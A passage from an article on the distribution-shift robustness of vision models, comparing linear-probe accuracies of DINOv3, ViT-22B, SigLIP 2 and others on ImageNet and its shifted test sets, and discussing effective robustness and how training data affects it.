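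The accuracies below come from Siméoni and colleagues, who trained linear probes on ImageNet. They copied the JFT results from Google's work, which used a slightly different procedure. The values of ρ again use the fit of Andreassen and colleagues.

| Model | Pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G | JFT, labels | 89.0% | 81.3% | 91.7% | 69.6% | +0.5 |
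| ViT-22B | JFT, labels | 89.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 74.3% | +1.6 |
| EVA-CLIP 18B | Images and text | 87.9% | 79.3% | 85.2% | 71.9% | +0.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 78.6% | +0.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Images and text | 89.3% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 80.2% | +0.3 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 66.4% | +1.1 |
| Web-DINO | Images only | 85.9% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 69.7% | +0.7 |
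| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 79.0% | +1.4 |

DINOv3 is within about a point of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, the strongest image-text models here, on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. By the 2022 meta-analysis's measure, it keeps 93% of its ImageNet accuracy on the five shifted sets. It therefore passes the 90% test with a linear probe and without text, although the meta-analysis had treated text as a requirement.

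DINOv3 and Noisy Student also have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (88.4% and 88.3%), so they can be compared without a baseline. DINOv3 is 1 point better on ImageNetV2, 2 on ImageNet-A, 10 on ObjectNet, 16 on ImageNet-R and 24 on ImageNet-Sketch. Some of the difference may come from how each group fitted its network to ImageNet. Even so, six years of progress seem to have improved accuracy almost entirely on the larger shifts. As with the hashtag networks, it is unknown how much of the gain on renditions comes from drawings and paintings among the Instagram images.

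More images alone did not produce the gain. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) introduced Web-DINO, a model trained without captions on two billion images of the kind used for CLIP. Its largest versions match CLIP at answering questions about pictures. On ImageNet-R, however, Web-DINO is 5.5 points behind DINOv2, a smaller network trained on 142 million selected images. It is 3 points ahead of DINOv2 on ObjectNet. The choice of images and the training recipe evidently matter as well as the number of images.

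The JFT networks show that training on class labels can also produce strong results under distribution shift. ViT-22B has the highest accuracy in the table on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. A network's reliance on shape can also survive fine-tuning. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* reports that a version fine-tuned on ImageNet relied on shape rather than texture 87% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% for most networks.

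No values of ρ seem to have been published for the 2025 models on ImageNet's shifted test sets. Siméoni and colleagues report effective robustness only for object detection on COCO-O, which has six kinds of shift. A detector built on DINOv3 scores 36.8 there, and the best competing detector scores 34.7. Those scores are on a different scale and don't measure classification. The values in the table, from +0.1 to +1.6, are about as large as those of the 2020 networks, and image-text models have some of the lowest. All but one of the models are at least two and a half points more accurate than the best standard model in the 2020 testbed, so an error in the baseline's slope could account for much of any one value.
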